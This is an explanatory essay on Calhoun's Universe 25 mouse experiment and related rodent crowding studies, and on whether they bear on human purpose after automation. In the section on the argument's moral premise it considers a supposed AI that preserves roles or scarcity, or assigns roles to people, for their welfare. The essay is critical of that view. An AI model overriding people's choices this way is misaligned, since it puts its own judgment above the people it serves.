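# What crowding and abundance experiments show about human purpose after automation

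## Why are mouse colonies cited in arguments about life after automation?

The American zoologist John B. Calhoun built enclosures for rats and mice, many of them at the National Institute of Mental Health in Maryland, and recorded what happened as the animals multiplied. The best known, Universe 25, began in July 1968 with eight mice in a walled pen with ample food, water and nesting material and no predators. The colony grew to about 2,200 mice, stopped reproducing and died out. Calhoun wanted his readers to think about people. "I shall largely speak of mice, but my thoughts are on man," he wrote, as quoted in *Mouse Heaven or Mouse Hell?* (2022), a history of the experiments in the magazine Distillations.

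Readers have long applied Calhoun's mouse experiments to human society but have rarely agreed on the lesson, and Distillations likens the experiments to a Rorschach blot. The biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* the year Universe 25 began, and environmentalists took the mice as a forecast for an overcrowded planet. The journalist Tom Wolfe had already described New York as a "behavioral sink", a term from Calhoun's earlier work with rats. Calhoun used it for animals gathering so compulsively at one feeding place that normal behavior breaks down. Later writers read Universe 25 as a case against the welfare state, or against a rich few who hoard the best of everything.

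According to the newest interpretation of Calhoun's mouse experiments, if AI and robots produce everything people need, people will be in the same position as the mice, with food and shelter but nothing to do.

### A warning inside an optimistic book

Diamandis and Kotler (2026), in *We Are as Gods*, tell the story of Universe 25 as a warning. The book, by entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and journalist Steven Kotler, came out in April 2026 and mostly celebrates technology. Its first chapter likens modern inventions, from retinal implants to delivery drones, to the miracles of the Bible. But it also has chapters called "The Dark Side of Abundance" and "The Paradise Paradox," and the mice belong with these darker themes. Danaylov (2026), in *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods*, introduces a podcast interview with Kotler by saying that mouse society collapsed from "the absence of challenge and meaning."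 He adds that the book quotes Calhoun, who saw no logical reason why a comparable sequence could not occur in a species as complex as man. Danaylov also says the mice had unlimited food, water and space, but the walls of their enclosure limited their space.

The fullest retelling of the book's passage comes from China. In July 2026 Huxiu, a business and technology site, carried an essay by a writer whose pen name means "Call me Ishmael." 叫我以实玛利 (2026), in *富足之后，迎来崩溃* ("After plenty comes collapse"), begins with the question that Calhoun supposedly set out to answer: what happens to a society once it has everything it needs? The essay then quotes the book's answer in Chinese. Neither hunger nor disease destroyed the utopia, Diamandis and Kotler write; the collapse of social bonds and behavior did. Their lesson is that plenty without purpose breeds collapse. (The Chinese sentence has the word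 for "responsibility" where the sense requires "plenty," apparently a misprint.)

叫我以实玛利 concedes that nobody knows whether the lesson from the mice holds for people, since nobody can run the experiment on a human society. A few lines later, it tells readers to embrace pain, drawing on the theory of the villain in *The Matrix* that human beings define their reality through suffering. That advice goes far beyond the evidence from the mice, and the essay should have been more cautious given its own concession.

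Six weeks later, *Scientists Sealed Eight Mice Inside A Rodent Utopia In The '60s* (Oliverio, 2026), published on a popular science site, blamed "overpopulation psychosis" instead, so the 1968 diagnosis is still circulating alongside the new one.

### The forecast that makes the mice topical

The new reading has an audience because prominent people in the technology industry now predict something like the mice's situation for humans. In November 2025 Elon Musk told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. Fortune reported that he compared having a job in the future to growing vegetables, which some people do because they like it, even though buying them is easier. He expects millions of robots to do the necessary labor and a "universal high income" to let everyone share in the output, though he has not specified how that income would work.

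Musk himself has doubts about this future. At a technology conference in 2024, he described a world where computers and robots do everything better than people and asked, "does your life have meaning?" He thought humans might still have a role in giving AI meaning. At Davos in January 2026, Larry Fink, who heads the asset manager BlackRock, asked him how people would have purpose in such a future. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Musk replied that nothing is perfect and that one cannot have both "work that has to be done" and abundance for all. He reasoned that if some work must be done and only some people can do it, the abundance does not reach everyone.

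Musk is saying only that plenty for all rules out *necessary* work. The gardener in his example still works, but by choice. Fink was asking whether chosen work can do for a person what necessary work does, and Musk did not answer that.

Musk had asked Diamandis a similar question on Diamandis's podcast earlier that month: whether a future in which people get all the things they want is the future they actually want. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Diamandis answered that people do not do well without challenges, and his co-host Dave Blundin added that people have historically been bad at creating challenges for themselves. Neither Diamandis nor Blundin mentioned the mice in that exchange, but Danaylov draws the same conclusion from the mouse experiments.

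Economists dispute Musk's timetable. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania told Fortune that she also expects full automation but doubts the date, partly because robots remain expensive and highly specialized. A delay would not ease the worry about purpose, but a milder outcome would. Diamandis and Kotler predict one in *Technology Solved Scarcity*, their summary of their book, where they write that abundance removes "low-leverage work" and leaves people the judgment, taste and sense of direction that machines do not supply. People's roles would then change but survive. The comparison with Universe 25 has force only if something closer to Musk's forecast comes true and human labor is no longer needed.

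### The argument in four premises

Nobody quoted so far sets out the whole argument from mice to machines. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The mice in Universe 25 had plenty.
2. The colony died because its members had no roles.
3. People would respond likewise.
4. So an AI that cares for people must preserve roles, or even scarcity.

The fourth premise is worded as a conclusion, but it does not follow from the other three because it adds the moral claim that an AI which foresees this harm ought to prevent it by keeping people in roles. The four premises also need quite different kinds of evidence, and a writer may have good evidence for one but none for another.

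Premise one needs a more careful description of the pen than most retellings give. Material plenty is a state in which food, shelter and goods do not limit any individual. A full food hopper shows that the colony had enough food in total, but not that every mouse could reach it or find a nest that a stronger mouse did not hold. Distillations rejects the reading that blames a few aggressive males for hoarding the best apartments, arguing that the mice had all the goods they wanted. That argument addresses total supply rather than access, so settling the question would require knowing which mice ate and slept where.

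### Three conditions in one pen

Premise two is a claim about causes, and here the popular story does the most damage, because it runs three conditions together.

The three conditions are too many individuals in a space, too few social roles, and plenty without effort. A social role is a position with recognized tasks and relations to others, such as a mouse holding a territory or a person working as a nurse. Plenty without effort means that animals get food and shelter whatever they do. Psychologists who study this last condition speak of control over rewards, which is how much an animal's or person's rewards depend on what they do.

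In human life, crowding, abundance and the lack of a social role can easily occur separately. A submarine crew is crowded, but every member has a job. When a mine closes, the town may have empty houses and hundreds of people without a role. An heiress can live on unearned money in a large house and chair a hospital board. In Universe 25 all three conditions were present in the same pen, so a writer can pick whichever suits the argument. 叫我以实玛利 uses all of them. In the essay's narrative, the trouble starts when numbers rise and young males can no longer win a territory or find a place in mouse society, but by the end the essay attributes the trouble to abundance.

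Even "plenty without effort" describes the mice badly, because although they got food easily, males had to fight constantly to hold a territory. Distillations notes that most of the mice faced far more competition than they would have in the wild. Anyone who argues that a lack of challenge killed the colony therefore has to say which kind of challenge was missing.

A proper test of premise two would separate the conditions. An experimenter might keep the number of mice per square meter fixed and add territories, or let males that lose fights leave. Another might keep the number of mice and territories fixed and make the mice work for their food. If the colony with spare territories flourished and the colony that had to work for its food still collapsed, premise two would look strong. This comparison requires more than one colony. The experimenter would also need to rule out causes unrelated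 to the three conditions, such as disease or inbreeding.

Density is the number of individuals per unit of space, while crowding is the experience of having too little space or too many unwanted contacts. High density doesn't always produce crowding. A concert hall and a full lift can hold the same number of people per square meter, but people may feel crowded only in the lift. Distillations reports that Calhoun's critics raised this point against applying his mouse findings to cities. People can also feel crowded at low density, as two people who detest each other may in a spacious flat. Researchers can ask people whether they feel crowded, but they have to infer crowding in mice from behavior, and may be tempted to infer it from the same behavior that crowding is supposed to explain.

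The distinction between the three conditions matters here because automation does not put more people into a space. Musk forecasts plenty without effort and, quite possibly, too few roles. If crowding killed the Universe 25 colony, the experiment provides little evidence about life after work.

Role loss, which may explain the colony's collapse, means having no social role, either because one was taken away or because none was ever open. Most of Calhoun's young males never had a role, because more of them survived than there were territories to hold. Automation could cause both kinds of role loss, for example when an accountant's job disappears at fifty or when nobody hires a school-leaver.

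### What "likewise" would have to mean

Premise three requires evidence about people. Calhoun said he saw no logical reason why a comparable sequence could not occur in humans, but this shows only that it is conceivable.

Some evidence about life after automation comes from people who already live without paid work or don't need it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on several such groups, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses, in countries from the OECD members to India, China and the Gulf states. None of these groups is a clean test of life after automation. Unemployed people usually lose income along with their role. Many retirees leave work by choice, at an age when everyone expects it. Lottery winners have plenty of money but may keep their jobs. Dependent spouses may have no employer but a full day of recognized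 tasks. Comparing the groups is more informative than studying any one of them, because each has a different mixture of the conditions that Universe 25 combined.

The mice stopped raising young, which is a fact about reproduction. The worry about automation concerns purpose, a person's sense of having aims worth pursuing, which researchers measure by questionnaire. Using the mice as evidence about purpose therefore means inferring what people would feel from what mice did, and that inference needs a defense.

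Purpose also differs from life satisfaction, which is a person's overall judgment of how life is going, and from momentary happiness, which is how the person feels when asked. Surveys often measure these instead of purpose. A father up at three in the morning with a sick baby may score low on happiness and high on purpose. A man who sold his company at forty may be satisfied with his life and enjoy most afternoons, but not know what his purpose is. A finding that lottery winners are satisfied would therefore not answer Fink's question, and a finding that the unemployed are unhappy would not show that they lack purpose.

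People without jobs may be missing the latent benefits of work, which are the things a job supplies besides pay: time structure, social contact, shared goals, status and regular activity. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that most of people's meaningful relationships now come from work. If he is right, someone who loses a job might suffer chiefly from loneliness, and the remedy for that need not involve a job.

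### The moral premise

Premise four is a moral claim, so no colony or survey can establish it. Even if the first three premises are true, it takes a moral argument to get from "people do badly without roles" to "an AI must preserve roles." Anyone making that argument has to explain what doing badly means, and whether a role has any value beyond what it brings, which philosophers dispute. They also have to explain whether an AI may keep people in roles they would rather give up.

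The AI considered here is welfare-maximizing, meaning that it aims to make people's lives go as well as possible on some account of what that means. What it would protect depends heavily on that account. If it scored lives by momentary happiness, it would have reason to protect purpose only where losing it made people miserable. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, Cave (2026) gives AI the more modest task of helping to establish the conditions for human flourishing while people decide which transformations they want. An AI with that task could keep many kinds of role open and let people take them up or not, whereas one that maximized welfare directly might assign roles if that were more efficient.

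The words "or even scarcity" need a separate argument. The value of roles justifies scarcity only if roles cannot exist without need, and Musk's gardener is a counterexample if gardening can give a person what a necessary job gives. On the podcast with Diamandis, Musk came close to the harsher view but backed away. He thought that a little hardship early in life probably helps people succeed, and wondered whether parents should create "artificial adversity". In The Singju Post's transcript, he says this is not easy because parents who love their children do not want to do it. An AI that withheld goods for people's own benefit would be doing it to everyone, and would need far better grounds than a parent's hunch that hardship helps.

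## What happened in Universe 25, and what did Calhoun conclude?

Calhoun ran his crowding experiments first on rats and later on mice, and popular accounts tend to combine the two. The rat experiments gave him the term "behavioral sink" and an infant death rate of 96 percent. The Universe 25 experiment came several years later, and only its mice stopped breeding altogether. Ramsden and Adams (2008), in *Escaping the Laboratory*, trace how the experiments spread through popular culture and note that writers nearly always retell the mouse work as rat work. Their oddest example is a 1995 Batman comic in which a villain called the Ratcatcher lectures rats on what humans did to their kind in "universe 133," which held mice.

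### The rats

The puzzle behind all of this work came from an outdoor experiment in Towson, Maryland. In 1947 Calhoun released five pregnant wild rats into a quarter-acre pen with plenty of food and little to fear. Based on the birth rate, he could have expected 5,000 adults after 27 months, but the population settled at 150. In *Population Density and Social Pathology*, an article for Scientific American, Calhoun (1962) wrote that few adults died, but hardly any young survived because social stress disrupted their mothers' care. Atlas Obscura's *The Doomed Mouse Utopia That Inspired the Rats of NIMH* makes the common mistake of saying the rats became too stressed to reproduce, when in fact they reproduced and then lost their litters.

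Calhoun then studied tame albino rats indoors, from 1955 to 1962 according to his monograph *The Ecology and Sociology of the Norway Rat*. Electrified partitions split a space of 10 by 14 feet into four pens, which the rats could move between by climbing ramps. The historians Adams and Ramsden, writing for the National Library of Medicine, describe two pens with one ramp each and two pens with two, so the pens formed a row with the single-ramp pens at either end. A dominant male could hold an end pen by guarding its only ramp. He kept the females there to himself and forced rival males out, mostly into the middle pens.

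Calhoun let six colonies grow to about 80 rats each, roughly twice the number he thought the space could hold with only moderate stress, and watched them for 16 months. In the first three colonies, the rats ate hard pellets through wire mesh, which was slow enough that a rat at the hopper usually had company. The rats came to associate eating with company and would rarely eat alone. At mealtimes, as many as 60 of the 80 packed into one pen while the other three pens stood nearly empty. This learned crowding is the behavioral sink, so the extreme density in the favorite pen was a result of the rats' behavior before it caused anything else. When Calhoun changed the feeding arrangements for the next three colonies so that the rats met less often at meals, no sink formed.

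The sink raised infant mortality, which Calhoun reports was up to 96 percent in the colonies that had one and 80 percent in those that did not. Both figures come from the most disturbed groups within each colony, although later writers often apply them to all the rats.

The rats' diet may have contributed too. In *From Mice to Men*, a lecture, Calhoun (1973) disclosed that the feed in a series of his rat studies had, without his knowledge, contained four times the normal amount of vitamin A. He repeated the work with two diets that differed only in vitamin A. Under severe crowding, mothers on the high-vitamin diet reared 24 percent of their young to weaning, compared with 54 percent for mothers on the normal diet. If the 1962 colonies ate the high-vitamin feed, crowding alone cannot explain all of their pup deaths.

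These rats did not die out either; Calhoun ended the colonies himself. Scientific American warned in its summary of the article that such behavior "can even lead to the extinction of the population," but that warning is based on a small follow-up. According to Gwern, in *Mouse Utopia*, a critical essay on the experiments, Calhoun spared eight of the healthiest rats from one colony, and they had fewer litters than expected and no surviving offspring.

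### The pen

Calhoun gave the full account of Universe 25 in *Death Squared* (1973), a paper he presented to the Royal Society of Medicine in London. The pen was a square, 2.57 meters on each side. Its walls held 256 nest boxes, which the mice reached by climbing wire-mesh tunnels. Low dividers that a mouse could easily cross split the floor into 16 sections.

Calhoun designed the pen to remove the things that usually kill mice, which he listed as predators, disease, bad weather, shortage of resources and emigration. Emigration is on the list because a mouse that leaves home in the wild often dies, so a wall that kept the mice in counted as protection. The wall later became central to his explanation of what went wrong.

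He also calculated how large the colony could grow before shelter or food ran short. At 15 mice to a box, there was enough shelter for 3,840 mice, and the food hoppers could have served 9,500. The colony peaked at about 2,200, which is 57 percent of the shelter limit and 23 percent of the food limit. Even then, about a fifth of the nest sites were usually empty.

These figures partly settle whether the plenty reached every mouse or only the strong ones. The hoarding theory, which Esther Inglis-Arkell proposed in Gizmodo and Gwern quotes, depends on "apartments" with a single entrance that an aggressive male could guard, but those dead ends were in the rat pens. Universe 25 had spare nest sites even at the population's peak, and the mice that took no part in society were in excellent physical condition, so they were certainly eating. However, many of the defeated males slept on the open floor,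 and we can't tell from the number of empty nest sites whether they could have moved into one safely.

At the peak, there were about 333 mice for every square meter of the 6.6-square-meter floor. That left each mouse 30 square centimeters, about half the area of a playing card. These figures somewhat overstate the crowding, because many of the mice were up in the nest boxes at any given time.

The outdoor rat colony at Towson stopped growing at a far lower density. Its 150 adults shared a quarter acre, about 1,000 square meters, so each had nearly 7 square meters of ground, slightly more than the entire floor of Universe 25. Rats are bigger than mice, and wild rats behave differently from tame mice, but those differences hardly account for a roughly two-thousandfold gap in density. A fixed limit on animals per square meter therefore can't explain why both populations stopped growing.

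### From eight mice to 2,200, and down to 27

Calhoun counted the days from July 9, 1968, when he put the founders, all white laboratory mice, into the pen.

| Day | Date | Mice | Mice per square meter of floor | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | July 1968 | 8 | 1 | Four pairs enter the pen |
| 104 | October 1968 | | | First litters |
| 315 | May 1969 | 620 | 94 | Rapid growth ends |
| 560 | January 1970 | 2,200 | 333 | Growth stops |
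| 600 | March 1970 | | | Last birth of a pup that survives |
| About 920 | January 1971 | | | Last conception |
| 1,444 | June 1972 | 122 | 18 | |
| 1,588 | November 1972 | 27 | 4 | Last count in the paper |

He divided this history into four phases. In the first, which lasted 104 days, the eight founders fought and settled in. In the second, the population doubled about every 55 days, and social groups formed and each took over part of the pen. In the third, which began after day 315, the population doubled only about every 145 days, and the violence and the neglect of young set in. In the fourth, the population declined. Pregnancies became rare, no pup born after day 600 survived, and the mice grew old.

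Growth had to slow eventually, because a colony that kept doubling every 55 days would have passed the shelter limit of 3,840 mice around day 460. But it slowed surprisingly early, at day 315, when the colony was using about a sixth of the shelter and was less than a third as dense as it later became.

Popular accounts get some of this history wrong. Atlas Obscura dates the count of 620 to August 1969, about three months late, and the last birth to May 1970. The last pup to survive was born around the beginning of March, and females kept conceiving for most of a year after that. Smithsonian Magazine describes Universe 25 as Calhoun's 25th attempt, after 24 that ended early for lack of laboratory space, which makes it sound like the last of 25 identical trials. Melchor's *Universe 25 Experiment*, in The Scientist, more accurately describes it as one long experiment in a series whose universes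 differed in their animals and conditions. Universe 25 had the largest population and the longest follow-up.

There were still mice in the pen at the last count when *Death Squared* appeared in January 1973. From the rate of decline over the previous months, Calhoun projected that the last male would be dead on day 1,780, in May 1973. The most persistent error about the experiment is to treat this projection as an observation, and many accounts say the colony died out on that day. Distillations states as fact that the population had fallen to zero by spring 1973.

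The colony appears to have died out. In *From Mice to Men*, which he delivered in April 1973 and published that October, Calhoun wrote that all the mice had eventually died of old age, but he gave no date. Atlas Obscura says the last death probably came in 1973, though nobody knows exactly when.

Universe 25 ended because almost no mice were born for three years and the existing ones died of old age. Retellings focus on the fighting, which maimed many adults and killed many pups but didn't wipe out the colony.

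### How Calhoun explained it

According to Calhoun, in an ordinary outdoor population, slightly more young mice reach maturity than the group needs to replace its dead and aging members. Those that find no place in the group leave. In Universe 25 they could not leave, and there were far more of them than usual because he had removed most causes of death.

By day 315 the pen held 150 established adults and 470 maturing young mice. Even if every adult had died that day, about three young mice would have been available to fill each adult's place.

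A place here means a social role: holding a territory, mating with its females or raising a litter under a male's protection. Calhoun says in *From Mice to Men* that mice could play social roles effectively only inside such groups. A young male who slept in an empty nest box therefore still had no place, because he had no mate and no territory that others respected.

The young males fought for places, and most of them lost. The losers withdrew and gathered in a mass on the floor near the center of the pen, where they did not approach other mice. The territorial males mostly ignored them after that, but the losers attacked one another. A group of males coming back from the food hopper might provoke a resting male into biting one of them savagely. The victim usually stayed where it was, even though it could have run, and it might later attack another mouse in the same way. Females without a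 place retreated to the upper nest boxes, where there was less violence.

All this wore down the mice who did have roles. Territorial males had to turn away newcomers day after day. They defended their ground less often and gave up some of it. Intruders began to reach the nests.

Nursing females took over the fighting normally left to the male and became aggressive toward their own pups as well. Some mothers maimed or killed their young in the first days of life. Calmer mothers nursed until the pups had fur and open eyes, then attacked them several days before weaning and drove them out, often breaking their tails near the base. Females also conceived less, lost more pregnancies and abandoned pups while carrying them between nests.

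The pups that survived expulsion had formed no strong bond with any adult. When they tried to interact with other young mice, the pen was so crowded that a third mouse usually walked between them before any relationship could develop. Most of the last generation therefore never learned how to behave toward other mice. They did not court, so they did not mate, and the colony had no more young.

The explanation hangs together well, and Calhoun had watched the animals closely for years. It is still a story that he pieced together afterward from one colony. As Melchor reports, he called the study "not normal science" and described it as the "observation and reconstruction of a process." He saw mothers attack pups after territorial defense broke down. He did not restore the defense in half the pen to see whether the mothers there would stop. At each step, then, we know the order of events better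 than we know the cause. (Disease and inbreeding are among the rival explanations.)

Calhoun's evidence for the shortage of roles is also less direct than his evidence for the surplus of nest boxes. He could count roles only by counting the mice who held them, and a colony with 150 established adults may have had 150 places, or 200 with some left unfilled. He argued that the established groups had taken all the desirable space. But this doesn't explain why 470 young mice, with most of the shelter capacity unused, didn't found groups in the less desirable boxes, when the original eight mice had managed to found theirs. Perhaps the established males broke up any new group before it could settle, or perhaps the traffic through the pen made a new territory impossible to defend. Either would fill the gap in his explanation, but each is a further claim about mouse behavior that would need to be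 tested.

### The beautiful ones

Calhoun called the males of the last generation the "beautiful ones." They never fought, so they had no scars, and they never approached females. They ate, drank, slept and groomed, and their coats were in excellent condition. In a 1972 film, which Adams and Ramsden discuss, he holds one of the survivors on his palm, points out its smooth fur and explains, "They never learned to court, so there was no mating."

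People who cite Universe 25 as a warning about a life of leisure usually mean these mice. The Washington Independent Review of Books' *Dr. Calhoun's Mousery*, a review of a recent book about Calhoun, describes most of the mice as "overly content" and compares their attitude to "hakuna matata," the carefree motto from *The Lion King*. The comparison is understandable, since the animals looked healthy and did nothing.

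The reviewer guessed that the beautiful ones were content, but Calhoun guessed the opposite. In *Death Squared* he wrote that "their spirit has died" and described them as capable of only the simplest behavior. Neither could know how the mice felt. Calhoun could establish only what they failed to do and something of how they had grown up. Their mothers had attacked them and thrown them out before weaning, so their upbringing was not sheltered.

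The females of that generation had changed too, though they have attracted less attention. Calhoun's team autopsied 148 females from a smaller colony that ran in parallel with Universe 25, all born shortly before that colony stopped growing. At a median age of 334 days, by which time a normal female would have had five litters or more, only 18 percent had ever conceived. Three were pregnant, each with a single embryo. Observers can easily miss a mating or a litter in a crowded pen, but pregnancy leaves scars in the uterus, so the autopsies could show that most of these females had never conceived rather than lost their litters.

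The number of survivors in Universe 25 can't show whether crowding was still stopping the mice from breeding or whether the mice had changed permanently. By June 1972 the colony had fallen to 122 mice. At that size it had once doubled every 55 days, but this time it did not recover. Calhoun found this striking, but the youngest mice were by then well over 800 days old and past breeding age, so it isn't surprising that they failed to breed at low density.

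Calhoun's colleague Halsey Marsden ran a better test by moving several groups of these mice into new, nearly empty enclosures while they were still young enough to breed. Although they had space and unclaimed territory, they built almost no social organization and showed little of the normal sequence of courtship, mating and care. Marsden also put some of them with mice of the opposite sex that had grown up in uncrowded conditions, but this hardly helped.

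Marsden's transfers show that something lasting that had already happened to the mice, rather than the crowding at the time, kept the last generation from breeding. A ruined upbringing would explain this, but so would any other lasting damage, and the transfers were not designed to distinguish between them. Atlas Obscura says that the transplanted mice "didn't remember how to do anything," but on Calhoun's account they had never learned.

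The difference between forgetting and never learning matters when using these mice as a model of people after automation. Universe 25 had two groups of mice without roles. The males on the floor were able to take a role and tried to get one, but failed. The beautiful ones, as far as Calhoun could see, never tried, and when Marsden gave them the chance they could not use it. The shortage of roles affected them only indirectly, through its effect on the adults around them. Someone who loses a job to a machine at fifty has grown up normally and knows how to work and live with others, so the beautiful ones are a poor model for that person. The males on the floor, who were not at all placid, are a closer one.

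### What Calhoun blamed

Near the end of *Death Squared*, Calhoun concluded that violence and social breakdown must follow if "opportunities for role fulfilment fall far short of the demand" from individuals who are able to fill roles and expect to. He was writing about people, but the description also fits the 470 young mice.

Calhoun also said outright that density itself was not the main factor, though Universe 25 is known as the overcrowding experiment. According to Adams and Ramsden, he always maintained that conflict came from the way a space was divided. The historians add their own comparison of Pruitt-Igoe, a notorious housing project in St. Louis, with expensive Park Lane, which had the same density but a different design.

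Calhoun's explanation involved crowding as well as social roles. Ramsden and Adams describe an idea central to all his experiments, that an animal can cope with only so many meaningful social contacts before it becomes stressed. He thought the best group size was 12 for both rats and people. In *From Mice to Men*, published the same year as *Death Squared*, he attributed the fate of the mice to "a history of overcrowding." He seems to have meant crowding rather than density, since an extra wall or a second doorway can reduce crowding without removing any mice.

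Calhoun's explanation depends on both a shortage of roles and crowding. The shortage comes first, producing the defeated males and exhausting the territorial ones. Crowding does its worst damage later, when interruptions keep the expelled pups from finishing an encounter. We can't tell how much each contributed, because in Universe 25 the number of mice without roles and the number of unwanted encounters rose together.

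In Calhoun's account, no mouse declines because food comes too easily or because it has too little to do. The founders had free food from the first day, and so did their children and grandchildren, who doubled the population every 55 days. Eating took the same effort throughout, but the number of young mice looking for a place changed around day 315. A single colony cannot rule out that ease does damage slowly, over generations, but Calhoun did not claim this. In his account, the territorial males failed from overwork, and their failure set off the rest of the collapse.

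Abundance did play a part. With ample food and no predators, hundreds of mice that would have died young in the wild grew up healthy and ready to compete. The wall then kept them in the pen, where established adults already held the available places. A colony with the same free food but a way out would help distinguish between the two explanations. If Calhoun was right, the colony should keep breeding because the surplus mice would leave, but if ease was to blame, the mice that stayed should decline anyway.

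## Do other rodent colonies collapse, and what could have caused this one to?

Biologists had been putting rodents in closed pens with free food since the 1940s, mostly to learn what besides hunger and predators stops a population from growing. Like Universe 25, their colonies nearly always stopped growing while they still had plenty of food, but far fewer died out. The colonies most like Calhoun's levelled off or recovered, and when researchers gave the animals more room, many could still breed.

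### Colonies that levelled off

The zoologist Charles Southwick studied enclosed colonies of wild house mice in the 1950s. In *The Biology and Psychology of Crowding in Man and Animals*, Southwick (1971) reported that as numbers rose, fights became more frequent and fewer pups lived to be weaned. *Behavioral changes due to overpopulation in mice* (Hammock, 1971), a master's thesis that reviews the earlier work, gives Southwick's figures. Pup survival averaged 59 percent in 129 litters that only females attended, but between 19 and 31 percent in 107 litters with an adult male in the nest box. One male reduced survival as much as several did. Adult death rates hardly changed, so population growth slowed mainly because fewer young survived.

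In England, Peter Crowcroft and F. P. Rowe found that their wild house mice stopped multiplying for a different reason. The females stopped conceiving, and when the two men let a colony spread into more space, females became pregnant again. The American biologist C. Richard Terman saw something similar in prairie deermice, which are only distantly related to house mice. His colonies stopped growing at very different sizes, although he housed and fed them alike. Most of the young born in them did not mature sexually while they lived there, but many became fertile once he took them out.

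Kessler's 1966 thesis, which Calhoun knew well, describes the experiment most like Universe 25. Gwern summarizes it in *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*. Kessler started his colonies with 16 pairs of mice from four strains and let two populations grow without limit. They reached more than 500 mice per square meter, 50% more than Universe 25 at its peak, which left each mouse less than three square inches of floor.

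In Kessler's crowded mouse populations, few females became pregnant and many infants died, and he described social withdrawal and aberrant sexual behavior. But the adults stayed healthy and the population sizes held steady. When he moved mice to roomier quarters, or connected enclosures so that they could leave, their behavior returned to normal and they bred. His two crowded populations also differed from each other in reproduction, mortality and behavior, even though he had set them up the same way. Universe 25 was only one colony, so this variation is a reason to doubt that its outcome reflects a general law.

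Hammock, a psychology student at Portland State University, had hoped to reproduce Calhoun's results. He put 16 Swiss Webster mice, a fast-breeding white laboratory strain, in each of three enclosures. Two were small boxes that he expected to become overcrowded with the first litters. The third had about nine times the floor area and was meant as an uncrowded control.

The boxes never filled. Their females bore 243 pups, and the adults killed and ate every one within three days of birth. On day 108 Hammock thinned one of the boxes to seven females and one male. The females then weaned 23 of their next 56 pups, 12 of the following 40, and none of the 84 after that. The large pen grew to 116 adults by day 136. Females there kept giving birth, but no pup reached weaning in the remaining 51 days.

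Hammock's own figures make it hard to accept his conclusion that a population has an innate knowledge of its comfortable density and will not exceed it if it has time to adjust. The large pen and the untouched small box both settled at about 60 mice per square meter, but the thinned box passed 200 before its pups stopped surviving. Hammock attributed this to a delay between births and their effects. In his pilot study the same strain had overcrowded its enclosure, and the only difference he could name was the floor, which was solid wood in the pilot and wire mesh in the main experiment. Thinning the box also cut the number of males from four to one, and going by Southwick's evidence, having fewer males near the nests may have helped the pups as much as the extra room did.

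A level population also doesn't prove that a colony will last. A mouse may live two years or more, so a colony in which no young survive looks stable for months before it starts to shrink. Hammock stopped watching his large pen 51 days after it peaked, and Universe 25 would also have looked fairly stable at that stage. Better evidence against inevitable collapse comes from the mice that bred again when conditions changed, in Hammock's thinned box and in Kessler's and Terman's transfers.

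### Newer enclosures and crowded cages

Nobody has repeated Universe 25 at full scale. Gwern has heard that a British university rejected one proposal on ethical grounds. But biologists keep mice in large enclosures for other purposes, and their records show how such colonies start.

*House mouse subspecies do differ in their social structure* (Mikula, Macholán and colleagues, 2022) describes four colonies descended from recently caught wild mice. Each began with six males and six females in an eight-square-meter arena with unlimited food. Unlike Calhoun's mice, these could leave by swimming across two small pools to an exit box, and the researchers removed any that stayed there for three days. The colonies peaked at 49, 91, 96 and 111 mice. The colony that reached 111 had nearly failed early on, when only one male survived in the arena.

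This appears to support only weakly the view that an exit prevents collapse, because the test was mild. At their fullest, the arenas held about 14 mice per square meter, whereas Universe 25 held 94 when its growth first slowed. The longest run lasted 272 days, and Universe 25 was also thriving at that point.

Börsch-Haubold, Montero and colleagues (2014), in *Genome-Wide Quantitative Analysis of Histone H3 Lysine 4 Trimethylation*, started two enclosures with 20 wild house mice each to test whether a change of environment alters chemical marks on genes. One colony got standard food, while the other got an energy-rich diet and longer days to imitate summer. Both grew over 36 weeks, and the summer colony grew so fast that the researchers had to remove 199 mice in three rounds.

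Cage studies reach densities much closer to Universe 25's. Paigen, Currer and Svenson (2016), in *Effects of Varied Housing Density on a Hybrid Mouse Strain*, housed 336 mice in single-sex groups of 3, 5, 8 or 12 per cage until they were 20 months old. Cages of 12 held about 240 mice per square meter, about 70 percent of Universe 25's peak. They saw no fighting at any density. Death rates did not depend on density. The highest rate was 22 percent, or four animals, among females housed three to a cage. Only 3 of 24 measures differed with density. Males in cages of 12 had less lean tissue, more fat and a slightly faster heartbeat.

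An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Effects of housing density in five inbred strains of mice*, included a line of BALB/c, the strain Calhoun used. At up to three times the recommended density, roughly the density of Universe 25 at its fullest, 22 of 27 traits did not change significantly. Adrenal glands, which usually enlarge under chronic stress, became lighter in the more crowded mice. But at least one other laboratory has found physiological effects in BALB/c females at only twice the recommended density.

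These results count heavily against density as a sufficient cause of the violence in Universe 25. They don't settle what crowding does in a breeding colony, because the caged males had no mates to fight over and no litters to defend. Density is also hard to isolate in cage experiments. Nicholson, Malcolm and colleagues point out in *The Response of C57BL/6J and BALB/cJ Mice to Increased Housing Density* that some researchers add mice to a cage of fixed size, which changes both the floor area per mouse and the number of companions, while others keep the group at three and shrink the cage. Southwick's observations suggest that density alone may explain little. He had seen white-footed mice with severe symptoms of crowding at one animal per 50 square feet, and others with none at two animals per square foot, a hundred times the density.

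| Colony | Founders | Way out | Peak | Outcome | Did the animals recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe 25: BALB/c mice | 8 | No | About 2,200 (333 per square meter) | Breeding stopped and the colony died out | Hardly, even after transfer |
| Kessler: four strains of mice | 16 pairs in all | Only when he connected enclosures | More than 500 per square meter | Numbers held steady | Yes |
| Hammock, small boxes: Swiss Webster mice | 16 in each | No | 16 in one, 43 in the other after thinning | No pups survived, except after thinning | Yes, for two rounds of litters |
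| Hammock, large pen: Swiss Webster mice | 16 | No | 116 adults | No pups weaned in the last 51 days | Not tested |
| Terman: prairie deermice | Small groups | No | Varied widely | Growth stopped | Many did, after removal |
| Southwick: wild house mice | Small groups | No | Varied | Growth slowed as litters failed | Not tested |
| Crowcroft and Rowe: wild house mice | Small groups | Only when they added space | Varied | Females stopped conceiving | Yes |
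| Mikula and colleagues: wild-derived house mice | 12 in each | Yes | 49 to 111 | Alive after seven to nine months | Yes, in the colony that nearly failed |
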